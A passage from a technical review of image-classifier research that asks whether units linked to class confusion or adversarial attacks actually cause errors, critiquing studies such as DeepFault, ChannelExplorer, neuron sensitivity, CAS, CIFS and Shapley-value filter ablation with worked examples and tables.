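A unit that works perfectly can also get a high suspiciousness score, so the experiment doesn't support Eniser and colleagues' conclusion that suspicious units have insufficiently trained weights. The floppy-ear unit provides evidence for "dog", so it is active on most cats that the network mistakes for dogs, but it may also be the reason the network recognises real dogs. In the last layer, such a unit has a negative $v_k$ for a cat whose closest rival class is dog, so raising the unit's output lowers the margin.

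This also explains why exciting suspicious units does more harm than exciting random ones, even if none of the suspicious units is faulty. Random units include some that support the correct class and some that support other classes, so their effects partly cancel out. Suspicious units are more likely to support the same wrong class. A fairer control would excite units that are usually active on images of dogs but have no particular link to errors on images of cats. If exciting these units caused misclassifications just as often, the suspiciousness score would add no information beyond which class each unit supports.

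A unit can also be active during errors without contributing to them:

- An earlier unit may misread a texture and pass the mistake on to dozens of later units, which then all look suspicious.
- Some feature of the photographs may cause both the error and the activity. If the network often fails on cats in long grass, a grass detector will get a high score even if the real problem is that the grass hides the cat's face.

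A researcher can tell these cases apart by holding the suspicious unit at its average output for correctly classified cats and running the 20 misclassified photographs again. If the network still classifies them as dogs, the unit was not necessary for the errors. If it now classifies them as cats, the unit contributed. The test must also include real dogs, since a change that corrects 12 cats but misclassifies 30 more dogs would not fix the network.

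Unit 3 in the digit network that Meyes and colleagues studied is an example of this trade-off. It contributed to errors on 5s but was also one of the most useful units in its layer, so a unit can cause some confusion without being defective.

Correlation is a problem in studies of attacks too, where researchers compare which channels become active for each class.

### Removing the channels that users suspected

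The user study in *ChannelExplorer* included an intervention, but its result is hard to interpret. Nine graduate students each spent an hour using the tool to examine how Inception-v3 processed 25 photographs of two kinds of shark, two kinds of cat and the African hunting dog. All of them agreed that the two sharks were the classes most easily mistaken for each other, but their choices of the layer where the confusion arose varied widely.

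The students then picked the channels that seemed to activate wrongly, using a heatmap with one row per channel and one column per photograph. If these channels had been contributing to the network's errors, removing them should have raised accuracy, but it left performance unchanged.

However, the students probably never picked channels that could have misled the network. The heatmap puts the channels that best separate the classes at the top, and every student chose from the bottom half, where channels respond in much the same way whatever the photograph shows. Removing the bottom 74% of channels hadn't affected average precision, so removing a few of them was bound to make little difference. The students found channels the network doesn't need, but other channels could still cause the confusion between sharks.

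A stronger test would remove channels that respond differently to the two sharks, especially those that are more active on the misclassified images. It would also measure how often the classifier confuses the two sharks before and after the removal, because a large change in one pair could barely affect overall performance. The researchers conclude that *ChannelExplorer* can only narrow a problem down to a range of possible regions and can't locate a faulty layer or channel exactly.

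### Retraining the layers that errors point to

*Critical Damping as a Momentum Schedule* (Pasichnyk, 2026) tests repair at the level of layers. The paper is mainly about training networks faster, but it also withdraws its previous version's claim that errors reveal which layers to retrain.

The diagnosis uses a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. Pasichnyk took the test images that the network misclassified, about 450 of 10,000, and computed the size of the training gradient in each of seven groups of layers. This gradient measures how strongly the error on an image would respond to a change in those layers' weights. It was largest in the third residual stage (10.56), the first convolution (9.14) and the second residual stage (8.58), and smallest in the final classifier (0.86).

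Pasichnyk also assigned each common confusion to one layer group and suggested a reason. Pasichnyk linked mistaking cats for dogs to the third stage because of face shape and fur, mistaking deer for dogs to the first convolution because of brown texture, and mistaking ships for airplanes to the second stage because of the ships' horizontal shape. Pasichnyk calls these causal explanations but describes no test of them. One simple test would be to retrain only the second stage and check whether errors on ships fell more than errors on cats. The actual repair changed all three groups together, so a corrected ship classification can't be attributed to any one of them.

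The previous version of the paper had retrained the three diagnosed groups, found slightly fewer errors afterwards, and taken this as a success. The new version asks whether any three groups would have done as well. With seven groups there are only

$$\binom{7}{3} = 35$$

possible choices, so Pasichnyk tried all of them on the same trained network, which started with 453 errors. Each time, he froze the other four groups and retrained the chosen three for 30 passes through the training data.

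| Retrained groups | Rank among 35 | Net reduction in errors |
|---|---|---|
| First convolution, first normalisation, third stage | 1 | 18 |
| First normalisation, third stage, fourth stage | 2 | 15 |
| First convolution, second stage, third stage (diagnosed) | 11 | 7 |
| First stage, fourth stage, final classifier | 35 | −20 |

A random choice would do at least as well as the diagnosed one 31% of the time, so the diagnosed choice was not clearly better than chance. This was true even though the diagnosis had the advantage of using the same test images on which the improvement was later measured.

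The 35 trials support only limited conclusions because they all started from one trained network and their accuracies spanned only about 0.4 percentage points. Two repeats of the diagnosed choice gave nearly identical results (7 and 8 fewer errors), but another combination scored 22 in an earlier experiment and only 9 in this one, so the exact rank is uncertain.

Pasichnyk argues that the ranking is still useful for avoiding harm, since combinations of low-ranked layers did worst. I am cautious about that too, because the second-best combination contains two of the three lowest-ranked groups, and the first normalisation layer, which ranked sixth of seven, appears in all three of the best combinations. On average, choices that included the top-ranked third stage did reduce errors by 6.2, while the others added 1.4. But retraining that stage might help whatever errors the network makes.

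Pasichnyk repeated the diagnosis on a network that was trained with a different method and made 647 errors instead of 453, and he got the same three groups. He takes this as a sign that the measure reflects the architecture. If so, it provides little information about particular errors. Measuring the gradients on correctly classified images as well would show whether the ranking is related to errors at all.

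The experiment didn't directly test channels, since each group contains many of them, and a good channel-level diagnosis could exist even though this layer-level one failed. But such a diagnosis should also be compared with alternatives, because retraining the chosen groups did reduce errors and seemed successful until Pasichnyk compared it with retraining every other option. DeepFault at least compared its units with random ones, but it never removed or retrained the units it identified. The evidence so far doesn't establish that channels found through class confusion cause the confusion, and there is even less evidence that they are responsible for a fragile boundary.

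### Are confused classes closer together?

The claim about classes is separate from the claim about channels and more plausible. Misclassified images are on the wrong side of a boundary. If images of a class are spread continuously across that boundary, many others should be just on the right side, where a small change can make the classifier get them wrong too.

That reasoning works only if the images are spread out in this way. The invented example below gives each image a distance to the boundary, which is negative if the image is on the wrong side. The distances follow a bell curve, except for the wrong labels in the last row. An attacker can move every image by 0.2.

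| Pair of classes | Average distance | Standard deviation | Errors on clean images | Further errors under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar classes | 1.5 | 1 | 6.7% | 3.0% |
| Well-separated classes | 3 | 1 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Classes uniformly close to the boundary | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.1% | 15.7% |
| Well-separated classes with 6.7% wrong labels | 3 | 1 | 6.8% | 0.1% |

In the first two pairs, more confusion goes with more vulnerability. The third pair has almost no confusion but is by far the easiest to attack. The fourth has as much confusion as the first but is only as vulnerable as the second. In an ordinary network, every pair may be more like the third, since nearly all of the network's images lie close to a boundary. Confusion on clean images would then be a poor guide to which classes an attacker can flip.

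Evidence from single images agrees with the first row. *Understanding the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks* found that misclassified images lie much closer to the boundary than correctly classified ones. It also found that the boundary kept moving towards the images late in training, when accuracy hardly changed. The distance to the boundary can therefore change separately from the number of errors.

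### Class-wise robustness

Benz, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Fairness*, measured each class's clean accuracy and its robust accuracy, the share of images the network still classifies correctly under attack. On CIFAR-10, which has the same number of training images for every class, cats were much more vulnerable than other classes. Cats and dogs also had the lowest clean accuracy. The differences between classes appeared with ordinary training and were larger after adversarial training.

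The same classes tended to be weak in different networks. Benz and colleagues listed each class's deviation from average accuracy for each network, then computed the cosine similarity between pairs of lists. It was above 0.93 for all pairs of architectures on CIFAR-10 and above 0.88 on ImageNet. It stayed above 0.97 when they changed the optimiser, the learning rate schedule or the regularisation on CIFAR-10. Two small networks trained on handwritten digits had a similarity of only 0.64, but they make so few errors that chance could easily change the pattern.

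This agreement makes it less likely that class weaknesses come from accidents in one network's channels. Channels could still be involved, because networks trained on the same images may learn similar ones. But if cats are hard for every architecture, the cause is probably in the data, and removing a suspicious channel from one network would not fix it.

However, robust accuracy overstates the link between confusion and fragility, because an image that the network gets wrong without an attack also counts as wrong under attack. Suppose clean accuracy is 70% for cats and 90% for ships, and an attack flips half of the correctly classified images in each class. Robust accuracy is then 35% for cats and 45% for ships, although both classes are equally easy to attack. Comparing the share of correctly classified images that the attack flips avoids this problem.

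More recent work on robust fairness, which tries to prevent some classes from being much less robust than others, uses confusion matrices computed under attack. *Enhancing Robust Fairness via Confusional Spectral Regularization* (2025) lets each column stand for a true class and leaves out correct answers. The entries in column $j$ then add up to the error rate of class $j$ under attack, and the error rate of the worst class is the largest column sum:

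$$\lVert C \rVert_1 = \max_j \sum_i |C_{ij}|$$

For example, if an attack makes the network classify 30% of cats as dogs, 15% as frogs and 5% as deer, the column for cats adds up to 0.5. If no other column has a larger sum, the worst-class robust error is 50%. By definition, the formula links robustness only to confusion under attack. Whether confusion on clean images predicts confusion under attack still has to be measured, most naturally by comparing the two matrices cell by cell.

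*Towards Fair Class-wise Robustness* (2025) describes methods that give vulnerable classes more weight during adversarial training. In the simplest form, the network minimises

$$\sum_k w_k R_k$$

where $R_k$ is the average loss of class $k$ under attack and the weights $w_k$ add up to one. Worst-class methods instead concentrate on the single weakest class. These methods treat the class as the thing to repair, and they don't need to know which channels are involved.

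### Distances between pairs of classes

Robust accuracy shows which class is weak but not which boundary the images cross. Identifying the boundary requires measuring the smallest change that makes the network classify an image of one class as another. *Can Intelligent Hyperparameter Selection Improve Resistance to Adversarial Examples?* (2019) measured this distance for every pair of handwritten digits, averaging over 100 images of each class because a single image can be unrepresentative. The distance depends on direction, so turning a 4 into a 9 may take a larger change than turning a 9 into a 4.

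These distances could be compared with a clean confusion matrix, but digits are a poor choice for this. A digit classifier that is 99% accurate makes 100 errors on the usual 10,000 test images. There are 90 ordered pairs of different digits, so the average pair has about one error, which is too few to rank the pairs reliably. A harder dataset such as CIFAR-100 would work better because the network makes more errors and many pairs of classes look alike.

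Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, studied which classes surround an image on CIFAR-10. They used 100 test images, ten from each class, all of which the networks classified correctly. For each image, they proceeded as follows:

1. They searched for the smallest change that made the network give any wrong answer.
2. They searched again for the smallest such change, but only in directions at right angles to those already found.
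3. They repeated this up to 50 times and recorded which wrong class the network chose each time.

Starting with correctly classified images avoids counting clean errors as vulnerability. The search can miss a smaller change, so the distances are upper limits.

Adversarially trained networks spread their wrong answers more evenly over the other classes than ordinarily trained networks did, for every class except birds and ships. Paiton and colleagues take this as a sign that, after adversarial training, how close a class lies to an image depends less on similarity of meaning. Yet Tian and colleagues found that all three of their attack-resistant CIFAR-10 networks still confused cats with dogs, birds with deer, and automobiles with trucks. If confusion on clean images largely determined which boundaries were near, we might expect the classes in these pairs to remain the most common ones around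 each other's images.

The two studies used different networks and training methods, so this is only weak evidence against a close link. The even spread also describes 50 directions together, so the nearest boundary, which matters most to an attacker, could still belong to the class the network most often confuses with the true one. With ten images per class, the pattern for any single class is quite uncertain.

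Paiton and colleagues also found that the training method affected images' distances from a boundary much more than the architecture or test accuracy did. Two networks can therefore make similar numbers of errors and still differ greatly in these distances. Confusion might help rank pairs of classes within one network, but it isn't a reliable way to compare networks.

Tian and colleagues call confusion errors "orthogonal" to adversarial perturbations because networks trained to resist attacks still make these errors. That doesn't follow, because the result shows only that this training doesn't remove the confusion. The boundary between cats and dogs could still be closer to the inputs than any other boundary in the same network.

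### Where the confusion comes from

Whether a confused pair has a fragile boundary also depends on why the network confuses it.

Wrong labels are the simplest alternative explanation for the confusion. *ChannelExplorer* reports that 50 ImageNet photographs labelled "tiger cat", a kind of domestic cat, formed two separate clusters in the network's later layers, and that one cluster consisted of tigers. A network that classifies these as "tiger" is right, but the confusion matrix records an error. The clear separation between the clusters suggests that the network tells the two animals apart well, as in the last row of the invented table. Inspecting or relabelling the misclassified photographs would reveal the wrong labels.

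Categories can also overlap, or contain very different things. *ChannelExplorer* found muskoxen and bulls in the single ImageNet class "ox", again in separate clusters. A network may confuse only one of these groups with another class, and the average for "ox" then describes neither group. In COCO, the problem is that objects appear together. The network sometimes predicted a mouse when a photograph showed only a keyboard, presumably because the training photographs often contained both. Removing a unit wouldn't correct that, since the network has learned a real regularity in its data.

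Benz and colleagues favour shared features as the explanation. Cats and dogs both have fur, four legs and similar faces, so few features are left to separate them. Of the three explanations, this one gives the best reason to expect a close boundary, because an attacker needs to change only those few features. But the distance to the boundary still depends on how easily an attacker can change them. Two classes that differ in one robust feature may be harder to attack than two that differ in many weak ones, as the classifier with 10,000 faint features showed.

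Benz and colleagues present shared features as a conjecture, and the agreement between architectures can't confirm it, because wrong labels and overlapping categories in the data would also make the same classes look weak in every network. One way to separate the explanations is to correct the labels, leave out photographs that fit both classes, and then compare confusion with distance for the remaining pairs.

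For class pairs, the claim is plausible but only partly supported. The classes a network confuses on CIFAR-10 are also among those with the lowest robust accuracy, though part of that overlap comes from how robust accuracy counts errors. Confusion is a reasonable way to choose which boundaries to measure first, as long as the measurement also includes pairs the network never confuses.

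## Which units change when a classifier is attacked

Errors on clean images don't show which units an attack would act on, so researchers attack images and compare each unit's output before and after. The units that matter for the original class and for the attacker's chosen class tend to change most. This is expected, since an attack could hardly succeed without changing them. Attacks also activate channels that are nearly inactive on clean images of the original class, and removing those channels would do little harm on those images. The main studies date from 2019 to 2021 and cover only convolutional networks.

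### Turning ski resorts into bedrooms

Bau and colleagues made the most direct comparison. For each scene class, they ranked the units in VGG-16's last convolutional layer by how much removing each one hurt classification of that class. They then used the Carlini-Wagner attack, which searches for a very small image change that produces a chosen wrong answer, and recorded how much the attack changed each unit's peak output, the highest value in its map.

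In one example, the attack made the network classify a ski resort as a bedroom. The units that detect snow, mountains, houses and trees, which mattered most for "ski resort", responded less. Units that detect beds, heads and sofas responded more, in parts of the photograph that contained none of these things. The average over 1,000 attacked images showed the same pattern, with the largest changes in the units most important to the original class and the target class.

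In this network, the units whose activations changed under attack were largely the ones that mattered on clean images. However, Bau and colleagues also found that important units mostly respond more strongly to images of their own class, so replacing the photograph with one of a real bedroom should also lower the activations of units important to the original class and raise those of units important to the bedroom class.

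Images of real bedrooms would make a good control for an attack that makes the network classify a ski resort as a bedroom. If the attacked image and a real bedroom change the same units by similar amounts, the pattern shows only that the network's output is now "bedroom". If the attack changes some units much more than a real bedroom does, those units are better candidates for weak points.

Scale could also explain part of the match. A unit whose output is usually around 20 can easily move by 2, while one usually around 2 would have to double to move as much. Zeroing the first unit also disturbs the network more, unless later weights compensate for its size. Dividing each unit's change by its normal variation across clean images would make the comparison fairer.

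### Neuron sensitivity

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Interpreting and Improving Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks with Neuron Sensitivity*, defined a unit's sensitivity as the average absolute change in its map:

$$\sigma_k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{1}{D}\,\lVert F_k(x_i)-F_k(x_i')\rVert_1$$

Here $F_k(x_i)$ is the map of unit $k$ on clean image $i$, $F_k(x_i')$ is its map on the attacked version, $D$ is the number of positions in the map and $N$ is the number of images.

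The choice of measure can affect which units seem to change. Suppose a map has four positions, with outputs of 1, 0, 3 and 0 on the clean image and 1, 2, 1 and 0 on the attacked one. The sensitivity is 1, because two of the four positions change by 2. The peak, which Bau and colleagues used, falls from 3 to 2. The average output, which several later studies used, is 1 for both images, so it does not show the change. *Improving robustness of convolutional neural networks using element-wise activation scaling* (2023) also works below the level of the channel, scaling individual elements, whereas earlier defences multiplied a whole channel by one factor.

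### A correlation that is partly built in

Zhang and colleagues tested whether sensitive units are also important. They attacked CIFAR-10 images with projected gradient descent (PGD), which changes the pixels in many small steps while keeping the total change within a limit. They aimed each attack at a chosen class and kept the images on which it succeeded. They ranked the units in the last feature layer of a VGG-16 network by sensitivity and by importance.

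The rank correlation ranged from 0.36 to 0.53 across target classes and averaged 0.428. In a ResNet-18 trained on 200 ImageNet classes, it was above 0.35 for more than 85% of the classes and above 0.40 for more than half.

However, "importance" here doesn't mean the damage from ablation. For an attack aimed at class $t$, Zhang and colleagues defined a unit's importance as

$$a_k'\,w_k^t$$

where $a_k'$ is the unit's output on the attacked image and $w_k^t$ is its weight for the target class. The output $a_k'$ already includes the change that sensitivity measures. For a unit that is silent on the clean image, the two are the same number. Some correlation is therefore built in.

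The invented example below shows how different the result can be with ablation. An attack makes a network classify a cat as a dog. Three units feed the network's cat and dog scores.

| Unit | Output, clean → attacked | Weight for "cat" | Weight for "dog" | Size of change | Contribution to "dog" under attack | Fall in clean margin if zeroed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog snout | 0.2 → 3.5 | 0 | 1 | 3.3 | 3.5 | −0.2 |
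| Cat ears | 3.0 → 2.8 | 1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 | 3.0 |
| Fur | 2.0 → 2.1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 1.05 | 0 |

The attack lowers the margin from 2.8 to −0.7, almost entirely through the snout unit. That unit ranks first for both sensitivity and importance as Zhang and colleagues define them, but zeroing it on the clean cat image would slightly raise the margin. The clean classification depends instead on the ear unit, which the attack hardly changes. An ablation test on clean photographs would identify the snout unit only if some of them showed dogs.

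The correlation of 0.428 therefore provides little information about high-impact units. It also can't be compared directly with the 0.3 that Ghorbani and Zou found, because they measured how units' contributions to an attack relate to their contributions to clean accuracy.

Zhang and colleagues also compared the 20 most sensitive units with the 20 most important ones, by counting the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one list into the other. They divided this count by the combined length of the lists and subtracted the result from 1 to get a similarity score. Two lists of 20 with no unit in common need 20 substitutions, so they score 0.5, the lowest score possible for lists of equal length. The average on CIFAR-10 was 0.554, which would mean about 18 edits and very little agreement on order, although the lists could share units in different positions. The lowest reported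 score was 0.46, which is below the possible minimum. Presumably the actual calculation differed from the published one, so these scores are hard to interpret.

The visual evidence is similarly circular. Zhang and colleagues marked the image regions that excited three of the most sensitive units and three of the least sensitive ones. Under attack, the sensitive units responded more to backgrounds and other meaningless regions, while the regions for the insensitive units hardly changed. The result for the insensitive units is expected, because a unit whose map barely changes will mark the same region before and after the attack. The paper also describes earlier work on critical data routing paths, the routes through a network that mostly preserve its performance. Researchers have used these paths to detect adversarial examples, but a changed path may be a consequence of the wrong answer as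 much as its cause.

### Turning sensitive units down

The suppression test in the same paper is better evidence because it changes the units and measures accuracy. Zhang and colleagues multiplied the outputs of the most sensitive 10% of units in VGG-16 by a factor $\beta$. As a control, they did the same to an equal number of randomly chosen insensitive units and averaged the results of three trials.

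With $\beta$ at about 0.7, the network whose sensitive units were turned down could no longer classify clean images, while the control network still could. This supports the claim that the units that change most under attack are, as a group, also important on clean images.

But the size of the collapse is surprising, since each unit kept 70% of its output, and other factors could explain part of it. Sensitivity is an absolute change, so the sensitive group probably contains many units with large outputs, which lose more when multiplied by 0.7. The effect may also compound across layers. If the scaling applied throughout the network, a signal passing through a sensitive unit in each of 13 layers would keep only about 1% of its strength. A control group with similar output sizes in the same layers would help separate these effects from the importance of what the units detect.

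At a milder reduction of $\beta = 0.95$, however, the network with the scaled-down sensitive units was more robust to attack, although both networks performed similarly on clean images. This is possible because, in the margin formula, scaling a unit by 0.95 cuts both its contribution to the margin and the change an attacker can make through it by 5%. The network can become more robust if that change is large relative to the unit's contribution. The advantage reversed as $\beta$ fell further, which makes sense because a network that can't classify clean images can't be expected to classify attacked ones.

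These attacks were small, changing each pixel by at most 2 on a scale of 0 to 255 in the main version. Zhang and colleagues don't say whether they recomputed the attacks for each value of $\beta$. If they didn't, some of the improvement could come from using attacks that weren't designed for the modified network.

They also trained networks to keep sensitive units stable. They added a penalty to ordinary adversarial training for the difference between a unit's outputs on clean and attacked images, and applied this penalty to different sets of units. The table shows the results for VGG-16 on CIFAR-10, with PGD attacks that change each pixel value by up to 8.

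| Units under the penalty | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| None (adversarial training only) | 85.1% | 37.4% |
| Most sensitive 10% | 86.0% | 39.6% |
| Random 10% | 83.5% | 35.5% |
| All | 85.2% | 37.9% |

The choice of units made a small difference. The random set's units changed less to begin with, so they received a weaker penalty, but that can't explain why penalising all units helped less than penalising only the sensitive ones. The gain of 2.2 points shows that the sensitive units are a useful target for training, but it doesn't show that they are the main route for attacks. Ordinary adversarial training had already raised accuracy under this attack from 0.1% to over 37%, and it made units less sensitive across the whole layer, not just in the top 10%.

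### Early and late layers

An attack's target class affects which units change, mainly in late layers. Zhang and colleagues aimed attacks at ten different classes and listed the most sensitive units for each target. The lists were similar across targets in early layers but varied a lot in late layers, both for VGG-16 on CIFAR-10 and for ResNet-18 on ten ImageNet classes.

They suggest that attacks exploit the same flaws in early layers, which detect edges and textures, but different fragile units in late layers, where detectors are more specific to classes. An early unit that changes regardless of the attack's target can't mark the boundary between two particular classes. It could be a general weakness, or it could have large outputs that respond to any change in the pixels. Late units are more specific, but some variation in which ones change is unavoidable, because different targets need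 different class scores to rise.

Changes also tend to grow as they pass through the network. To compare layers, Zhang and colleagues divided each unit's change by the size of its clean output. With pixel changes of up to 2, the average ratio for the sensitive units of the ordinary VGG-16 rose from 0.72 in the tenth convolutional layer to 1.48 in the thirteenth, where the change was on average larger than the clean output. In the adversarially trained version, the ratio rose from 0.12 to 0.23 between the same layers. With random noise, the ratio in the ordinary network peaked at the third layer, dropped suddenly, and then rose again.

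The ratios were much higher right after a ReLU, reaching 20.60 after the ReLU that follows the twelfth convolutional layer, compared with 1.09 just before that ReLU. Zhang and colleagues conclude that ReLU layers amplify the error. But a ReLU can't increase the absolute error, because turning negative values into zero never increases the difference between two numbers. The ratio rises because the ReLU shrinks the clean output in the denominator. Suppose a map has two positions, with values of −3 and 0.1 on the clean image and −1 and 1 on the attacked one. The total change is 2.9 and the ratio is 0.94. After the ReLU, the change is only 0.9, but the clean output is now 0.1, so the ratio is 9.

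The units with the highest ratios therefore tend to be almost inactive on the clean image. Zeroing such a unit has little effect on the classifier's output for that image, so ranking units by relative change may favour those that an ablation test on the same images would rank low.

The same may apply to vision transformers. *Mechanistic Understandings of Representation Vulnerabilities and Engineering Robust Vision Transformers* found middle-layer neurons that were important only on attacked images, and a test on clean images could easily miss them.

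### Channels that are rarely active on clean images

In *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Channel-wise Activation Suppressing*, Bai, Zeng and colleagues (2021) examined channels that show little activity. They counted how often each of the 512 channels in the last feature layer of a ResNet-18 was active on CIFAR-10 images of one class. They treated a channel as active if its average output exceeded 1% of the largest output in the layer.

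On clean images, some channels were active almost always and others rarely. Attacked images activated the channels more evenly, often activating the rare ones and inhibiting the frequent ones. Attacks also raised average outputs. The pattern held for other classes and other thresholds (0.5% and 5%), and a similar spread appeared on dog photographs from ImageNet. Adversarial training brought the clean and attacked frequencies closer together, but attacks still activated some of the rare channels. Gorton and Lewis later observed a comparable spread in ResNet-18 when they counted features instead of channels.

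Bai and colleagues call the rare channels redundant and less important for predicting the class. But a channel that is rarely active on airplanes, and may matter little for recognizing them, could be the main evidence for ships. An attack that makes the classifier mistake an airplane for a ship would probably activate that channel. Removing it would then barely reduce accuracy on airplanes but greatly reduce accuracy on ships, which is consistent with what Bau and colleagues found for target classes.

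Averaging could also exaggerate how evenly the activity is spread. If an attack makes the classifier label some airplanes as ships, others as birds and others as trucks, each group may activate only a few channels, but the combined count will look evenly spread. Counting activity on real images of ships, birds and trucks in the same proportions would show how much of the effect comes from this mixture.

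In *CIFS*, Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2021) sorted the channels of a ResNet-18 by their last-layer weights for the correct class instead of by activation counts. They called channels with positive weights positively relevant and the rest negatively relevant. In an ordinary network, clean images mostly activated the positively relevant channels, while attacks amplified the negatively relevant ones. After adversarial training, the activation patterns for clean and attacked images were much closer, but many of the roughly 150 channels with the lowest weights were still much more active under attack.

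The last-layer algebra predicts the direction of these changes, but not how much of the damage comes from the increases and how much from the decreases. In these networks, a substantial part seems to come from raising channels that count against the correct class. As with the snout unit, ablating such a channel would show its importance only on images of another class.

### Suppressing those channels during training

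Both teams then tried to make networks more robust by suppressing the channels that attacks over-activate. If attacks depended on these channels, suppressing them should have helped a lot.

Bai and colleagues' method, CAS, attaches a small extra classifier to a late layer. This classifier learns a weight for each channel and class. During training, the network multiplies each channel by its weight for the true class. At test time the true class is unknown, so the network uses the weights for the class the extra classifier predicts.

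Yan and colleagues' method, CIFS, also makes an early prediction, but uses the two highest-scoring classes. It calculates how strongly each channel supports those classes and multiplies the channel by a non-negative number based on the result, which brings channels with negative relevance close to zero. Using two classes makes it more likely that the true class is included when the first guess is wrong. An adversarially trained ResNet-18 ranked the true class first on 46.6% of attacked images and in the top two on 71.7%.

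The table gives robust accuracy for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. AutoAttack is a standard combination of several strong attacks. The figures are for networks at the end of training unless otherwise noted.

| Test | Adversarial training only | With CAS | With CIFS |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 20 steps (Bai and colleagues) | 46.5% | 48.9% | – |
| AutoAttack (Bai and colleagues) | 41.9% | 44.7% | – |
| Adaptive PGD, 20 steps (Yan and colleagues) | 46.6% | 45.3% | 51.2% |
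| Adaptive PGD, 100 steps (Yan and colleagues) | 44.7% | 43.2% | 48.7% |
| AutoAttack (Yan and colleagues) | 44.0% | 42.7% | 46.2% |
| Adaptive PGD, 100 steps, at the best point in training (Yan and colleagues) | 49.5% | 45.7% | 49.8% |

CAS looked far better under some weaker attacks. Adding it to TRADES, a variant of adversarial training, raised accuracy from 50.9% to 67.2% under one version of the Carlini-Wagner attack, but only from 47.5% to 48.4% under AutoAttack. So most of the larger gain came from the Carlini-Wagner attack missing adversarial images that existed.

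Yan and colleagues showed the problem by varying how much the attack targeted the extra classifier. When the attack did not target it, the CAS network's accuracy was 88.5% under 20-step PGD, higher than its 86.7% on clean images. The attack clearly failed, since it raised accuracy, so the 88.5% is not evidence of robustness. When the attack concentrated on the extra classifier in one layer, accuracy fell to 45.3%, slightly below that of the network without CAS.

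Bai and colleagues found that CAS raised robustness under AutoAttack by 2.8 points, while Yan and colleagues found that it lowered it by 1.3. Yan and colleagues trained their own networks and used 2,000 images and a smaller set of attacks, so their small loss could easily be due to chance. They were also comparing CAS with a method of their own. CAS probably changes robustness by a few points at most, and it is uncertain whether the change is a gain or a loss.

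CIFS did better, with gains at the end of training of 4.0 points under 100-step adaptive PGD and 2.2 points under AutoAttack. But networks often become less robust late in adversarial training as they overfit, and CIFS reduced that decline. When Yan and colleagues compared each ResNet-18 at its best point in training, the gain shrank to 0.3 points. A larger network was more robust at its best point without CIFS. Combining CIFS with TRADES also lowered accuracy under 100-step PGD, from 48.8% to 43.7%. Much of the benefit may therefore come from less overfitting rather than from closing off a route for attacks.

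Choosing channels by importance can create a new weak point. When CIFS chose channels using only the highest-scoring class, accuracy was 47.2% whether the attacker targeted the early prediction, the final one or both. Yan and colleagues infer that once an attack fooled the early prediction, the final answer was wrong too, because the network had selected channels for the wrong class and suppressed those that supported the right one.

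Bai and colleagues checked that suppression itself mattered. Accuracy under 20-step PGD was 44.2% with the extra classifier alone and 48.9% with channel scaling added. But training with either method changes weights throughout the network, so the results can't isolate the effect of any one channel. Even with over-activated channels suppressed, the networks misclassified about half of the attacked images, so attacks can evidently succeed without those channels being as active as before.

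## Experiments that remove or swap units under attack

Finding out what particular units do under attack requires editing them in a trained network. Ghorbani and Zou did this with Inception-v3. Theirs is probably the most direct comparison between the filters that clean accuracy depends on and those that an attack depends on.

### Dividing the credit among filters

Ghorbani and Zou scored each filter by its Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a team's result among its members. In a network with a set $N$ of $n$ filters, filter $i$ has the value

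$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}} \frac{V(S\cup\{i\})-V(S)}{\binom{n-1}{|S|}}$$

where $V(S)$ is the network's performance when only the filters in $S$ are working and all others output their averages. The invented example below has just two filters.

| Working filters | Clean accuracy | Attack success | Success minus accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 10% | 0% | −10 |
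| A only | 60% | 30% | −30 |
| B only | 30% | 80% | 50 |
| Both | 90% | 100% | 10 |

Adding A to the network raises accuracy by 50 points if B is missing and by 60 if B is present, so A's value for accuracy is the average, 55. B's value is 25, and the two values add up to the whole rise from 10% to 90%. For attack success, A's value is 25 and B's is 75.

Inception-v3 has far too many subsets of filters to test them all. Ghorbani and Zou instead removed filters one at a time in random order, recorded the change after each removal, and averaged over about 3,000 orders. They stopped each run early once the network no longer worked, typically after about 10% of the filters were gone. They used most of their measurements to decide which filters belonged in the top 100.

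### What happened when they removed the top filters

Removing the ten filters with the highest values for accuracy lowered Inception-v3's accuracy from 74% to 38%, and removing the top 20 lowered it to 8%. Removing 20 random filters made no difference. Accuracy on single classes also depended on a few filters. Removing 20 filters chosen for the class "carousel" lowered accuracy on carousels to 8%, although that figure comes from only 25 photographs.

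Ghorbani and Zou attacked each image with 30 steps of PGD, pushing it towards a randomly chosen wrong class and changing each pixel by at most 16 on a scale of 0 to 255. When they removed the 16 filters with the highest attack scores, the attack's success rate fell from nearly 100% to 0.1%, while clean accuracy fell only to 67%. An attack counted as a success only if the network predicted the chosen class, so a failed attack could still cause an error. However, the edited network also classified a large share of the attacked images correctly.

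Removing 16 filters chosen for their importance to accuracy would presumably have left accuracy between 38% and 8%. Removing the attack's top filters lowered accuracy on clean images by only seven points, so they can't have included many of the filters most important to accuracy. They still mattered somewhat for clean images, since removing random filters didn't lower accuracy.

### Why the correlation of 0.3 is hard to interpret

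The rank correlation between the two sets of scores was only 0.3, partly because the attack score subtracts clean accuracy, as in the last column of the table. Shapley values are additive, so a filter's value for the difference between two quantities is its value for the first minus its value for the second. A's attack score is therefore 25 − 55 = −30, and B's is 75 − 25 = 50. A contributes to the attack, but its score is negative because it contributes more to clean accuracy.

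Adding the accuracy values back would give the correlation between accuracy and attack success alone. If $r$ is the original correlation and the attack scores vary $k$ times as much as the accuracy values, the corrected correlation is

$$\frac{rk+1}{\sqrt{k^2+2rk+1}}$$

With $r = 0.3$, the formula gives 0.81 if the two sets of scores vary equally, 0.64 if the attack scores vary twice as much, and 0.46 if they vary five times as much. The formula holds for ordinary correlations but only roughly for rank correlations, and Ghorbani and Zou don't report how much either set of scores varies. The real overlap is probably well above 0.3, but we can't say by how much.

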